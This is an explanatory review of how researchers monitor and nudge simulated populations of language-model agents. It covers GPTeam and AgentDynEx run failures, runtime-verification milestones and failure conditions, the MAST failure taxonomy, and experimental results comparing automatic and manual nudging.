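# Monitoring and steering language-model agent populations while they run

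## What agent populations are and how their runs fail

An agent population is a group of language-model agents that act, talk and remember in a shared simulated environment. Researchers build these populations to see what social behaviour arises in them, such as how news travels, whether rivals cooperate, and what students do about a strict homework policy. A run is one execution of a simulation, from its starting configuration to its end. Many runs stall or stray from the intended scenario before anything of interest can happen, so a person or a program has to monitor them. Researchers disagree about what the monitor should do when a run goes wrong.

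### How a simulated population works

A language model by itself only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. A developer turns a language model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code called a harness. The harness assembles the model's input text, processes its output, calls any outside tools and tracks state between calls.

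*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for putting many such agents into one world. The researchers placed 25 agents in Smallville, a village in the style of the game The Sims, for two simulated days. They gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others heard about it, and five of those came.

A month after that paper, a small team of developers released GPTeam, an open-source program that lets anyone run a similar simulation by editing a configuration file. Each agent starts with a name, a public biography that the other agents can read, a private biography, some directives and an initial plan. It then repeats a five-step loop.

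1. Observe. The program collects the latest events in the agent's current location.
2. Remember. It stores each event as a line of text and asks the language model to score how important the event is.
3. Plan. If the agent has run out of plans, the model receives its biography, directives and situation and returns five new ones, each with a place, a start time, a maximum duration and a condition for stopping.
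4. React. The model decides whether recent events are a reason to continue, postpone or cancel the plan at the top of the list.
5. Act. The program ranks the agent's memories by a weighted sum of importance, recency and similarity to what is going on, puts the best matches into the prompt, and carries out what the model proposes, for instance a remark to somebody or a move to another room.

*GPTeam* (itstimconnors, alecvxyz and colleagues, 2023) describes the human-like agent as an illusion that comes from the memory system and a string of separate prompts. When people say an agent "remembers" or "decides", they are using shorthand for the steps above.

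In GPTeam, an agent perceives only what happens in its own location and can speak only to agents there. If the professor announces an assignment while a student is in the cafe, the student won't know about it until someone passes it on. This rule makes secrets and gossip possible, but it also means that one agent leaving at the wrong time can hold up the rest of the run.

### Mechanics, dynamics and emergent behaviour

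*AgentDynEx* (Ma, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for setting up, watching and repairing GPTeam runs. It uses the distinction between mechanics and dynamics from game design. The mechanics are the rules, places, roles and permitted actions that the designer fixes. The dynamics are how the agents act and relate to each other during the run.

They illustrate the format of a configuration with a small classroom, a simplified sample that they did not use in their experiments. It has one professor, three students, a classroom and a cafe. Professor Robin must announce a late policy (10% off for each day), set three assignments and stay in the classroom. Olivia wants to succeed at any cost, Luffy overthinks and procrastinates, and Saul will not overwork to meet a deadline. The students can go back and forth between the two rooms. All of this is mechanics. (The sample also contains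 a slip: Robin's biography speaks of five assignments and the directives of three. A designer easily overlooks that sort of thing, and a language model may well act on it.)

In the example run that Ma and colleagues sketch, Saul distracts Luffy in order to copy his homework, and Luffy drops Saul and pairs up with Olivia. The configuration file specifies neither event. This behaviour is emergent, meaning that it arises from the agents' interaction. The mechanics of the simulated world still shape it. Ma and colleagues remark that students may never suggest cheating in a world without a room that the professor cannot enter.

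They count emergent behaviour using their own unit, the "notable dynamic", which is an act that fits an agent's configuration but that its directives don't require. This is a fairly low threshold, since handing in homework late counts even in a scenario about a late-work policy.

### Twenty-eight untouched runs

Before building their system, Ma and colleagues measured how often GPTeam runs succeed when nobody intervenes. Two people with experience of such simulations wrote configurations for four scenarios, and the team checked that each configuration could produce at least one successful run. They then ran each configuration seven times using GPT-4, with three to seven agents per scenario and a 25-minute limit. A run counted as complete if it reached its stop condition (the state the designer considers finished) within the limit, without logical flaws or impossible actions.

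| Scenario | Agents | Stop condition | Completed | Notable dynamic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom with a late-work policy | 1 professor, 3 students | All students submit 3 assignments | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Promotion at a technology company | 1 manager, 4 engineers | One engineer wins promotion after 3 tasks | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Finding a prom date | 7 students | 6 students pair up, 1 stays single | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
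| Surprise party | 4 friends | The party takes place | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Total | | | 6 of 28 | 16 of 28 | 4 of 28 |

The trouble in most of the 22 failed runs was that nobody took the next step. In eight of them, going by the reasons that Ma and colleagues list, the agent in charge never made an announcement on which everything else depended. The professor gave no due dates and the students waited until time ran out; the manager never mentioned the promotion; or the engineers finished their tasks and no promotion followed. In seven more the agents deliberated without end. Prom couples agreed to go together and then kept "considering" it, and five of the seven surprise parties never got past the planning. (A 25-minute limit cannot separate a party that would never have happened from one that was merely slow in coming.)

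The remaining seven failures are odder. Three runs failed because agents attempted impossible actions. For example, students tried to submit homework through an online portal that did not exist, and one student asked another to the prom from a different location. In two prom runs, students agreed to go with several partners because they forgot their earlier promises. In the last two runs, the agents drifted off task. The students in one spent the whole time on questions about due dates and other irrelevant matters. In the other, the friends got distracted in the park, and this seems to be the run in which a bird permanently took over the conversation. Ma and colleagues also describe a class whose students all decided to plan a vacation instead of finishing school.

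Some of these failures follow from the way agents work. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a critical review of the field by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), explains that in a purely text-based world, the same model may have to propose an action and also represent whether the action is possible. College courses do have online portals, so a model with nothing to check against will readily use one. Agents forget promises for a different reason. A memory system that retrieves text by similarity has no way to mark one line among many as a lasting commitment. A similar failure occurred in Smallville, where an agent named Tom recalled that he was to discuss the mayoral election with the hostess at her Valentine's party, but was not sure that there was a party.

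Conversations that never end are an old problem too. In an early version of GPTeam, agents ignored each other's remarks until they had finished their current plan. When the developers told them to put dialogue first, they exchanged greetings and platitudes forever. The developers fixed this by telling agents to reply whenever it would be rude not to. That instruction also affected how polite all the agents were, and Ma and colleagues replaced it because they wanted agents who could ignore or snap at one another if it suited their character.

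Sixteen of the 28 runs showed at least one notable dynamic. Prom students acted as each other's wingmen, an employee secretly competed while cheering on the team, and a party planner kept the secret when the guest of honour pressed for it. Only four runs both completed and showed a notable dynamic, and Ma and colleagues conclude from this that respecting the mechanics is essential for notable dynamics to emerge. Their counts do not really support this, because notable dynamics appeared in four of the six completed runs and in twelve of the 22 failed ones. Even if completion and notable dynamics were unrelated, one would expect between three and four of the 28 runs to have both. The overlap is small mainly because so few runs completed, and six completed runs are too few to settle whether the two are related.

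A broken run provides no evidence about what would have happened after the break. If a simulated class never receives its first assignment, the run provides no evidence of how students behave by the third, even if their conversations in the library are lively.

### Do better models fix it?

The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, or at least in the cheaper ones. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall where agents can propose rules and vote on them. Agents who run out of energy die. Five copies of the town ran for 15 days with ten agents each. Four copies each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. Those on Grok 4.1 Fast were all dead within four days, after a wave of violence and arson.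 The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but did not coordinate. They made proposals in the town hall but never voted, and all of them died well before the 15 days were over.

These results come from one representative run per world, although the team repeated each configuration several times and saw the same broad outcome. Whether the GPT-5-mini world counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the run. Extinction is an informative result for Akkil and colleagues, who were asking what different models would do under identical rules, but the run is useless for studying how agents vote.

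Drift also persists. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three agents talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped changing much. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten in cosine distance, which compares numerical representations of text and is 0 when they point in the same direction. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely. None of the thirteen remedies tested, from more random sampling to mixing models from different makers, reliably broadened the conversation.

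That set-up is deliberately bare, and a classroom with deadlines gives agents more to talk about. A single model fed its own output levelled off in much the same way, which suggests that the narrowing can happen without a group. Still, the result is a warning that in long runs a population can keep producing new-looking sentences long after it has stopped making progress.

### The dilemma

Without intervention, a run often never reaches the situation the researcher set out to study. In the GPTeam study, this happened in nearly four in five runs, even though the team knew the configurations could work. If the professor forgets to announce the homework, someone can step in and have the professor announce it. AgentDynEx makes small corrections like this, called nudging. The run then shows how these students respond to an assignment, but it may no longer show what the class would have done by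 itself. Restarting from the same configuration file won't recover that, because the run unfolds differently each time.

Few people would mind in the case of a missing announcement. Other cases are harder, because what looks like a malfunction may be the behaviour the researcher was hoping to find. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (2025) goes furthest in this direction, proposing that hallucination and memory drift, which engineers usually treat as flaws to suppress, should serve as starting points for open-ended inquiry. This is little help to a researcher who has a specific question about late homework when the class is discussing a bird.

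One behaviour in Smallville could have been either a failure or a habit the agents had developed. Many agents at first had lunch at the cafe, but some learned of a nearby bar and began to go there instead, although the designers had meant it as a place to meet later in the day. Park and colleagues listed this among the agents' erratic behaviours, "unless the town had spontaneously developed an afternoon drinking habit". If someone had moved the agents back to the cafe at noon, the village would have looked more believable, but nobody would have had reason to ask whether the agents had formed a habit.

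## Declaring milestones and failure conditions and checking them during a run

A monitor here means a program, a language model or a person that reads the record of a run as it grows and judges how the run is going. It needs a standard to judge against. For example, a monitor could have classed lunch at the Smallville bar as a fault only if somebody had declared beforehand where the agents were supposed to eat. Ma and colleagues added two kinds of declaration to GPTeam's configuration for this purpose. A milestone is a state the run should reach if it is to show what the researcher wants to study. A failure condition is a state or event that shows the run has gone wrong, such as students submitting homework through a portal that does not exist. Neither contains instructions for the agents. For a simulated couple, Ma and colleagues suggest dating, proposal and marriage as milestones, which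 the agents can reach in many different ways.

### What an unfinished run can establish

Computer scientists studied this problem as runtime verification long before language-model agents existed. Runtime verification means checking a single execution of a program against a stated property, often while the program is still running. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that the method works on black boxes, because it needs only the observed behaviour and no model of the system. This makes it suitable for language-model agents, because nobody can predict their next message from the code.

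A safety property holds if some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined liveness in *Defining liveness* and proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Failure conditions express safety and milestones express liveness. A designer needs both because, as the newsletter Computer Things notes, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Safety checks alone would not flag a class that waits 25 minutes for an announcement.

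During a run the monitor has only the beginning of the story. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts, which depend on how the record could continue:

- If every possible continuation satisfies the condition, the verdict is true (satisfied).
- If no possible continuation satisfies it, the verdict is false (violated).
- Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive (still open).

Their example is a rule that something must not happen until a program has called its start-up function. The classroom equivalent is "no student submits assignment 1 until Professor Robin has announced it". The condition is permanently violated if a student submits first, and permanently satisfied if Robin announces first. Before either event it is open, so either verdict from a two-verdict monitor would be misleading. The example also illustrates Alpern and Schneider's theorem, since the condition combines a safety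 part (no early submission) with a liveness part (the announcement does come).

A definite verdict is permanent. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves this for monitors in general. A definite verdict holds for every possible continuation of the record, so it still holds as the record grows. The monitor can therefore report at the first event that settles a condition and then stop checking it.

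Checking a condition during a run usually takes little computation. One technique rewrites the condition after every event so that only the outstanding parts remain. "Olivia, Luffy and Saul all submit" becomes "Luffy and Saul submit" once Olivia has handed in her work. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that this technique is sound and complete for finite records under their account of the three-valued logic. Bauer and colleagues instead translate the condition in advance into a small machine that changes state with each event. They tried this on a standard collection of conditions from software practice, and almost all the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

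### Why a milestone needs a deadline

A milestone such as "Robin eventually announces assignment 1" can never be judged "violated" while the run is going, because however long Robin has been silent, the announcement could still come. Failure conditions have the opposite problem, since one such as "no student ever uses an online portal" can be violated at any moment but can't be confirmed until the run ends.

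A monitor can never confirm or rule out some conditions during a run. Suppose the designer asks that every question a student raises should eventually get an answer. Any record of the run so far could continue with all questions answered, or with a new question that nobody ever answers. The lecture notes call a record "ugly" if no continuation can settle the condition, and a monitor will output "inconclusive" forever for such a record.

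*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes splitting the open verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". An unbroken failure condition is presumably true, and an unreached milestone is presumably false. This makes the display more informative but doesn't help detect trouble, because every milestone is presumably false when a run starts.

The remedy is to write the deadline into the milestone. Temporal logic writes "eventually *m*" as F *m*, and "*m* within *d* minutes of the start" as F[0,*d*] *m*. At minute *t*, the verdict on the second form is:

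- satisfied, if *m* has happened at or before minute *d*;
- violated, if *t* is later than *d* and *m* did not happen in time;
- open, if *t* has not passed *d* and *m* has not happened yet.

A milestone with a deadline behaves like a failure condition, where the failure is that minute *d* passes without *m*. A deadline can also be counted from another event, as in "each announcement leads to a submission within eight minutes". Bauer and colleagues developed a timed version of their logic for such conditions, although its monitors are harder to construct.

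The 25-minute limit on GPTeam runs is a kind of deadline, but a verdict at the end of the run comes too late for anyone to act on it. An earlier deadline leaves time for a correction, though it may treat a slow run as a failed one. The logic doesn't determine where to set the deadline, but a designer who has a few successful runs can take the longest time any of them needed to reach the milestone and add a margin.

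Time in a run can be measured in agent turns or text processed instead of minutes. This can be fairer when the provider's servers are slow, because ten minutes may then contain very few turns. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent teams doing business and software tasks, limits each attempt to two hours and to 5, 10 or 15 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), depending on the workload.

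### The order of milestones

AgentDynEx tracked its milestones in strict chronological order, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. In one scenario, friends planning a trip had to choose a destination, arrange accommodation and set a budget. The agents started with the budget, but the destination was the first milestone, so the system kept trying to steer them back to it. A human operator, in contrast, let them settle the budget and return to the destination afterwards.

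The specification was at fault here. A strict order of three milestones accepts only one of the six possible sequences, and a strict order of five accepts only one of 120. The trip requires only that the friends choose a destination before they book a place to stay, and they can set the budget at any point. This is a partial order, which lists only the pairs in which one milestone must precede another, and it accepts three of the six sequences. Each required pair is easy to check, since "no booking until there is a destination" has the same form as the rule about announcing homework.

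The dependencies are easy to see in production tasks. In one task from *AgentWorld* (2026), another benchmark for agent teams, ten agents make swords and an axe. Miners dig ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the weapons. The smelter needs both materials before it can start, but they can arrive in either order. Social scenarios have fewer such constraints, and a designer can easily mistake an order that seems natural for a necessary one.

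When agents act in different rooms at the same time, the log lists their actions in an order that may be meaningless. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines a three-valued monitor that gives the same verdict for every equivalent ordering of independent events. The general form of this monitor can become extremely large. A designer who needs to check the order of only a few pairs of events can avoid the problem by declaring only pairs that depend on each other.

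### Stalls, broken rules and irrelevant turns

AgentDynEx responds when a run stalls, violates the mechanics, or moves in an irrelevant direction. Each problem leaves a different trace in the record.

A single log line can show a broken rule. If Professor Robin must stay in the classroom and the log places him in the cafe, the monitor can report the event and the minute. A stall does not appear in any single line, because the evidence is that something has not happened, so the monitor needs a deadline to determine when to report one. An irrelevant turn is even harder to detect. When the students plan a vacation, every line may be in character and within the rules, and the problem is the topic of the conversation.

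A monitor that checks only milestones and deadlines can't distinguish the silent class from the vacationing class. That requires another condition, such as at least one remark about the coursework in every five-minute period, and a person or program to judge which remarks are about the coursework.

Repetition can suggest a stall but doesn't prove one. A check for it would have flagged the prom couples who kept "considering" their options. Bauer and colleagues warn against inferring an endless loop from a state that appears twice, because the observed record usually contains only part of the system's state. An agent that has said the same thing three times may have picked up a memory that changes what it says the fourth time. A limit on repetitions is still useful as a deadline, but reaching it doesn't show what the agents would have done next.

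A monitor also cannot simply flag every action that contributes nothing, because most actions can be like this even when agents share a clear goal. *AgentWorld* traces which actions in a finished task causally contributed to the outcome. Its best model completed 52.0% of tasks, and only 32% of its actions contributed. People in a simulated village have less reason to be efficient than these agents did.

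### Conditions on the whole population

Many research questions concern the group, such as whether a rumour has spread or a norm has taken hold. Researchers usually write milestones for these questions as a threshold on the share of agents. If *N* agents are in the run and *k*(*t*) of them hold a belief at minute *t*, the milestone might be that *k*(*t*)/*N* reaches at least 0.5 by minute *d*.

In a small population, the exact wording of a threshold can decide whether it is met. In Smallville, 12 of the 24 agents other than the host heard about the Valentine's party, which meets "at least half" but not "more than half". Counting the host makes it 13 of 25, which meets both. With three students, the share can only change in steps of a third. Because agents forget things and change their minds, the designer also has to decide whether the share must stay at or above the threshold or only reach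 it once.

The specification must define what counts as evidence of a belief, because the log doesn't record beliefs as events. The evidence could be a statement by the agent, a relevant line in its memory, or the right answer when asked. Asking is the most direct method, but a question that enters the agent's memory changes the run, and Bauer and colleagues hold that a monitor should ideally leave the system's behaviour unaltered. Asking a copy of the agent avoids changing the run.

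An agent who hears the rumour but dismisses it should also count towards how many agents the news reached, but not towards how many believe it.

Other group conditions involve relations between agents. In the prom scenario, six of the seven students have to pair up, so the condition should require that each of the six has exactly one partner and that the partner names them in return. Counting the students who have said yes to somebody is not enough, because one student may have said yes to three people.

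### Fixed rules and model readers

Fixed rules, which are ordinary code that looks for defined events, can check the log for milestones and failure conditions. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind for single agents that repair software. It turns the agent's log into a graph, with a node for each distinct action and a link from each action to the next, so that repeated edits and backtracking show up as loops. The rules also look at what came earlier in the log, because the same command can serve different purposes at different times. For example, running a test helps to locate the bug before the agent has changed any code, and checks the repair afterwards.

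This monitor takes less than ten milliseconds and makes no calls to a language model. Liu and colleagues tested it on 86 tasks where the agent had run into trouble in repeated attempts. They combined it with warnings to the agent and, where possible, a return to an earlier step, and the trouble disappeared in 94.1% of cases. That figure measures detection and correction together, so it doesn't show how accurate the detection was.

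Programming agents act through commands that a program can recognise. GPTeam records an event when an agent moves or speaks, so a rule can easily check who is in the cafe. Almost everything else is conversation, which is harder to check. A search for "submit" and "assignment 1" would match both a submission ("Here, I'd like to submit assignment 1") and a question ("When do I have to submit assignment 1?").

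A language model can usually tell these two apart. In AgentDynEx, Claude 3.7 Sonnet summarises the log and, every 60 seconds, compares progress with the declared conditions. This method handles paraphrase and can detect irrelevant turns, but it has drawbacks that a fixed rule avoids. A summary such as "the students are discussing the assignment" may omit that Saul was out of the room when Robin announced it. A condition that has been met is also no longer guaranteed to stay met, because the model can mark Olivia as having submitted at minute 8 and as not having submitted at minute 9.

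The two methods combine fairly naturally. A language model can read each new remark once, translate it into a defined event, such as "Olivia submits assignment 1 to Robin", and cite the log line that supports it. Fixed rules can then count the events and check their order and deadlines, tasks at which language models have no advantage. The model will still misread some remarks, but a person can trace each error to the cited line.

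### A classroom, minute by minute

The log below is invented. It uses the sample classroom of Professor Robin, Olivia, Luffy and Saul. Suppose the designer declares three milestones and one failure condition:

- Robin announces assignment 1 by minute 3.
- At least two of the three students have heard the late policy by minute 6.
- All three students submit assignment 1 by minute 10.
- No student submits homework through an online portal.

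| Minute | Event (invented) | Announced by 3 | Policy heard by 6 | All submitted by 10 | No portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robin, Olivia and Luffy are in the classroom, Saul is in the cafe | open | open | open | open |
| 2 | Robin announces assignment 1 but forgets the late policy; Luffy leaves for the cafe | satisfied | open | open | open |
| 4 | Olivia asks about late work and Robin explains the penalty | satisfied | open (1 of 3) | open | open |
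| 5 | Olivia goes to the cafe and passes on the assignment and the policy | satisfied | satisfied (3 of 3) | open | open |
| 7 | Luffy says that he has uploaded his homework to the course portal | satisfied | satisfied | open | violated |
| 8 | Olivia hands in her homework to Robin in the classroom | satisfied | satisfied | open (1 of 3) | violated |
| 9 | Luffy and Saul discuss a beach holiday | satisfied | satisfied | open (1 of 3) | violated |
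| 11 | They are still discussing it | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |
| 13 | Saul hands in his homework, late | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |
| 15 | Luffy hands in his homework, late | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |

The monitor reacts only after minute 10, and its verdicts would have been the same if Luffy and Saul had sat in silence at minute 9 instead of having the holiday conversation. Without the deadline, the third milestone would have still been open at minute 11 and would have been satisfied at minute 15.

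The third milestone is also a mistake, because it made the monitor report late work as a failure in a scenario meant to show how students respond to a policy on late work. A better milestone would require that by minute 15 every student has either submitted assignment 1 or told Robin that it will be late, and this run would meet it. Tight deadlines suit events that everything else depends on, such as the announcement, but the behaviour under study needs room to vary.

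The portal condition is too strict if the designer cares only about errors that persist. Luffy recovers from his error and hands in his homework properly, but the verdict stays at "violated" because definite verdicts are permanent. In that case, the condition should require a valid submission within ten minutes of any attempt to use the portal, which Luffy achieves in eight.

### Specifications from task-performing teams

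Researchers who build agent teams for practical work have produced many ready-made milestones and failure lists. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests teams in six scenarios: writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database errors, coding, bargaining, and playing the deception game Werewolf. It splits each task into loosely defined milestones. In the research task, for example, a team can reach one by answering five key questions about its proposal or by improving an earlier set of answers. A language model monitors the work and records which milestones the team has reached and which agents contributed.

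The score is the average share of milestones to which an agent contributed. With *N* agents, *M* milestones and *n*ⱼ contributions by agent *j*, it is

KPI = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*_N) / (*N* × *M*).

This score rewards shared work, which makes it a poor measure of whether a run is on course. The number of milestones reached is more useful. If a team reaches every milestone and each is the work of one agent, the score is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents, so a team of five gets 0.2. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they went from one agent to seven, and attributed this to the greater complexity of collaboration. Some of the fall may simply come from dividing by the number of agents.

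A language model also rated how well the agents communicated and planned. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, at 75.00, and the lowest task score, at 0.21. All five models are now old, but the gap is a good reason to define milestones by what has happened in the environment rather than by how constructive the agents' conversation sounds.

The most widely used list of failure conditions is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had human experts closely read the records of 150 runs and derive categories from the failures they found. They then had a language model apply the categories to 1,642 records from seven frameworks. The model's agreement with human annotators was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

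MAST groups 14 kinds of failure into three categories. Problems in the system's specification and design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and faults in checking or ending the task 23.5%. The most common kind was repeating a completed step, at 15.7%. Not recognising when to stop accounted for 12.4%, and drifting from the task for 7.4%. These resemble the stalls and irrelevant turns in GPTeam. However, the percentages describe teams that mostly write code and solve set problems, and there is no reason to expect the same mix in a simulated school.

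Some entries in MAST's list of failures would do harm if a designer copied them into a social simulation. The list includes withholding information and ignoring what another agent has said, but a surprise party depends on withholding information, and Ma and colleagues deliberately let their agents ignore each other. Other entries, such as ending a task too early, apply only once the run is over.

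Later work has also found gaps in MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three failures in groups of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. Two fitted the taxonomy. In one, criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view, and in the other, later agents based a confident forecast on unchecked evidence. The third, in which agents moved towards a midpoint as they sought consensus, matched no single entry cleanly. A monitor that checks agents one at a time would probably miss this group effect.

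*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures among agents that each keep a private state, which is closer to the situation in GPTeam. Three of MAST's entries, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, assume a shared process and have no counterpart in the new list. The new list instead includes failures that can only occur among separate agents, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has an ability it needs. No agent's own record shows that anything is missing, so the failure condition has to refer to several agents' records. It is met when one agent can do a job, another needs it done, and neither has found out about the other by the deadline.

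## First position: nudge the run back towards its milestones

Ma and colleagues argue that a run in trouble should get the smallest repair that lets it continue. For example, someone might supply a missing announcement and then let the agents decide how to carry on. The researchers call this kind of repair a "nudge", a term they took from behavioural economics, where it means a light intervention that steers people while leaving them free to choose.

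Ma and colleagues prefer this to changing the agents themselves. Giving the agents a shared list of who is going to the prom with whom, for example, would stop students from agreeing to go with several partners. But it would also mean that nobody could keep a secret or be the last to find out, and they think realistic social behaviour depends on agents knowing different things. They also want to intervene early, whereas existing debugging tools mostly help a person inspect and repair a run after it has gone off course, when one small failure may already have caused several others.

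### Setting up a run

AgentDynEx begins before the run with the Configuration Matrix, a form with six columns for agents, actions, locations, milestones, the stop condition and failure conditions. Each column has an "idea" cell and a "grounding" cell, which makes the idea concrete enough to simulate. The user describes the scenario in a sentence. A language model then proposes contents for each cell, taking into account the cells already filled in, and the user edits or accepts them. Once all twelve cells are full, the model converts them into a GPTeam configuration file.

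A February 2026 version of the paper includes the prompts and a worked example, in which an invented sociologist sets up the prom scenario. She chooses an odd number of students so that they will compete for partners. The grounding cell adds crushes that mostly don't match: George likes Alice, Alice likes Bob, Bob wants Felicia, Felicia likes Charlie, and Charlie wants Danielle. The milestones include the first, second and third couples, and one failure condition is that everyone waits for someone else to make the first move.

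Milestones and failure conditions are not supposed to tell agents how to behave, but the prom configuration printed by Ma and colleagues evidently includes failure conditions in the agents' instructions. Every student's directives include a warning that endless discussion, or waiting for others to ask first, will make the simulation fail, and a limit of three rounds of talk with any one person before making a decision or moving on. A designer who wants to know whether shy students would ever ask anyone should delete those lines before starting the run.

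### Watching the run

Every 30 seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the latest log and gives the run a status colour. Green means the run is progressing as expected, yellow means it has stalled, and red means it has met a failure condition. The prompt includes instructions to use red sparingly and to allow time for a new run to get going.

Every 60 seconds, the model also writes two summaries for the user. One lists where each agent is, what it is doing and what has changed. The other reports unexpected social behaviour and must quote the log lines that show it. A milestone counts as reached only when all the agents it requires have acted, and talking about submitting homework doesn't count as submitting it. When in doubt, the model should stay at the current milestone. If the agents reach a milestone and then undo it, the model should mark it as incomplete, so its verdicts can change, unlike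 the permanent ones in runtime verification.

A separate check, also every 60 seconds, decides whether to intervene. The model receives the log, the summaries, the milestones and the failure conditions. It replies either that the simulation is running smoothly or with a problem and a solution. The solution can contain only two kinds of step:

- move an agent to another location;
- have an agent say something, which everyone in the same location hears.

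The model should pick the least disruptive repair that would solve the problem. In the prompt's example, students spend too long discussing their homework. The solution is to move the professor to the classroom and have them say that assignment 1 is due and ask for submissions. The prompt also covers agents talking to people who don't exist. If a professor asks a non-existent "Sarah" for her homework, the repair is to have the professor ask the real students by name.

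### How a nudge enters the simulation

GPTeam keeps a database in which it records every move and every remark as an event. A nudge is one more entry in that database. In the sample classroom, suppose that Robin has still not announced assignment 1 after four minutes, while Olivia and Luffy wait in the classroom and Saul sits in the cafe. A nudge would work like this:

1. The check finds that the students are waiting and the first milestone is still open.
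2. The model proposes that Robin say, "Assignment 1 is ready. Tell me when you have finished it."
3. AgentDynEx writes this sentence into the database as a remark that Robin made in the classroom.
4. On their next turns, Olivia and Luffy observe the remark, and GPTeam stores it in their memories as it would any other event.
5. Each student then keeps or changes their plan. Olivia may start at once, and Luffy may put it off.

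Saul hears nothing. Somebody has to tell him, or another nudge has to move him to the classroom before Robin speaks.

The students treat the inserted remark as an event in the world because it reaches them the same way as every other event. Ma and colleagues describe this as changing what an agent observes, not what it must do.

An operator can also nudge the run by hand, using a screen that shows where each agent is. The operator either picks an agent and a destination or types a line for the agent to say. These are the same two moves that automatic nudging uses, but the operator doesn't have to choose the smallest repair or wait for the next check.

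### Repairing the configuration between runs

Nudging leaves the configuration file unchanged, so the next run may start with the same fault. Holistic reflection repairs the file between runs. It is called "holistic" because the model considers both the original set-up and the log of what the agents did.

The model works from two lists of problems and solutions. The first, compiled by two of the researchers, covers general faults such as agents asking a human for help or restarting tasks they have finished. The user builds up the second for the particular scenario, with entries such as the non-existent homework portal. The model proposes fixes, the user decides which to apply, and the model rewrites the configuration. AgentDynEx stores all the versions in a tree so the user can compare them.

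Some fixes are routine. If a professor forgets to announce an assignment, for example, the new directives can tell the students to ask for it. Other fixes change the behaviour the researcher wants to observe. The prompts in the February version recommend raising the stakes, for instance by writing in an agent's biography that failing to plan the party is "EXTREMELY EMBARRASSING". If the agents show no urgency, the general list suggests telling all of them to feel more anxious as time passes.

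The prompts include a remedy for a class in which nobody cheats. It adds a study room for students only and tells the students that they can discuss assignment answers there without the professor seeing. But in the same version, Ma and colleagues warn that a designer can't simply instruct agents to hand in work late when they are stressed, because this would undermine the purpose of the simulation. The study room comes close to instructing the students to cheat, so if they then do, the researcher has mainly learned that they respond to suggestions.

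### Forty-two scores

Ma and colleagues tested nudging on seven new scenarios with three to seven agents each. Every scenario had five milestones and a limit of about 25 minutes, and they scored each run by the number of milestones completed. They compared no nudging, automatic nudging and manual nudging, each with the original configuration and with one repaired by holistic reflection. Each scenario's repaired configuration came from a single untouched run, and all three reflection conditions used that same configuration. In the automatic conditions, AgentDynEx applied every nudge the model recommended.

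| Scenario | No nudging | No nudging, reflection | Automatic | Automatic, reflection | Manual | Manual, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate competition | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Planning a trip with friends | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Choosing partners for assignments | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Group project at school | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Roommates sharing chores | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
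| School election | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Practice schedule for a sports team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 1.14 | 2.43 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 4.86 |

The conditions differed significantly (p < 0.01) in an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the spread within the groups would explain. The researchers then compared pairs of conditions with Tukey's HSD, which adjusts for the number of comparisons.

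| Comparison | Means | p |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic against no nudging | 2.43 and 0.71 | 0.0001 |
| Manual against no nudging | 3.00 and 0.71 | 0.001 |
| Manual against automatic | 3.00 and 2.43 | 0.49 |
| Automatic against no nudging, both with reflection | 2.71 and 1.14 | 0.012 |
| Manual against no nudging, both with reflection | 4.86 and 1.14 | 0.001 |
| Manual against automatic, both with reflection | 4.86 and 2.71 | 0.001 |
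| Manual with reflection against manual without | 4.86 and 3.00 | 0.002 |
| Automatic with reflection against automatic without | 2.71 and 2.43 | not significant |

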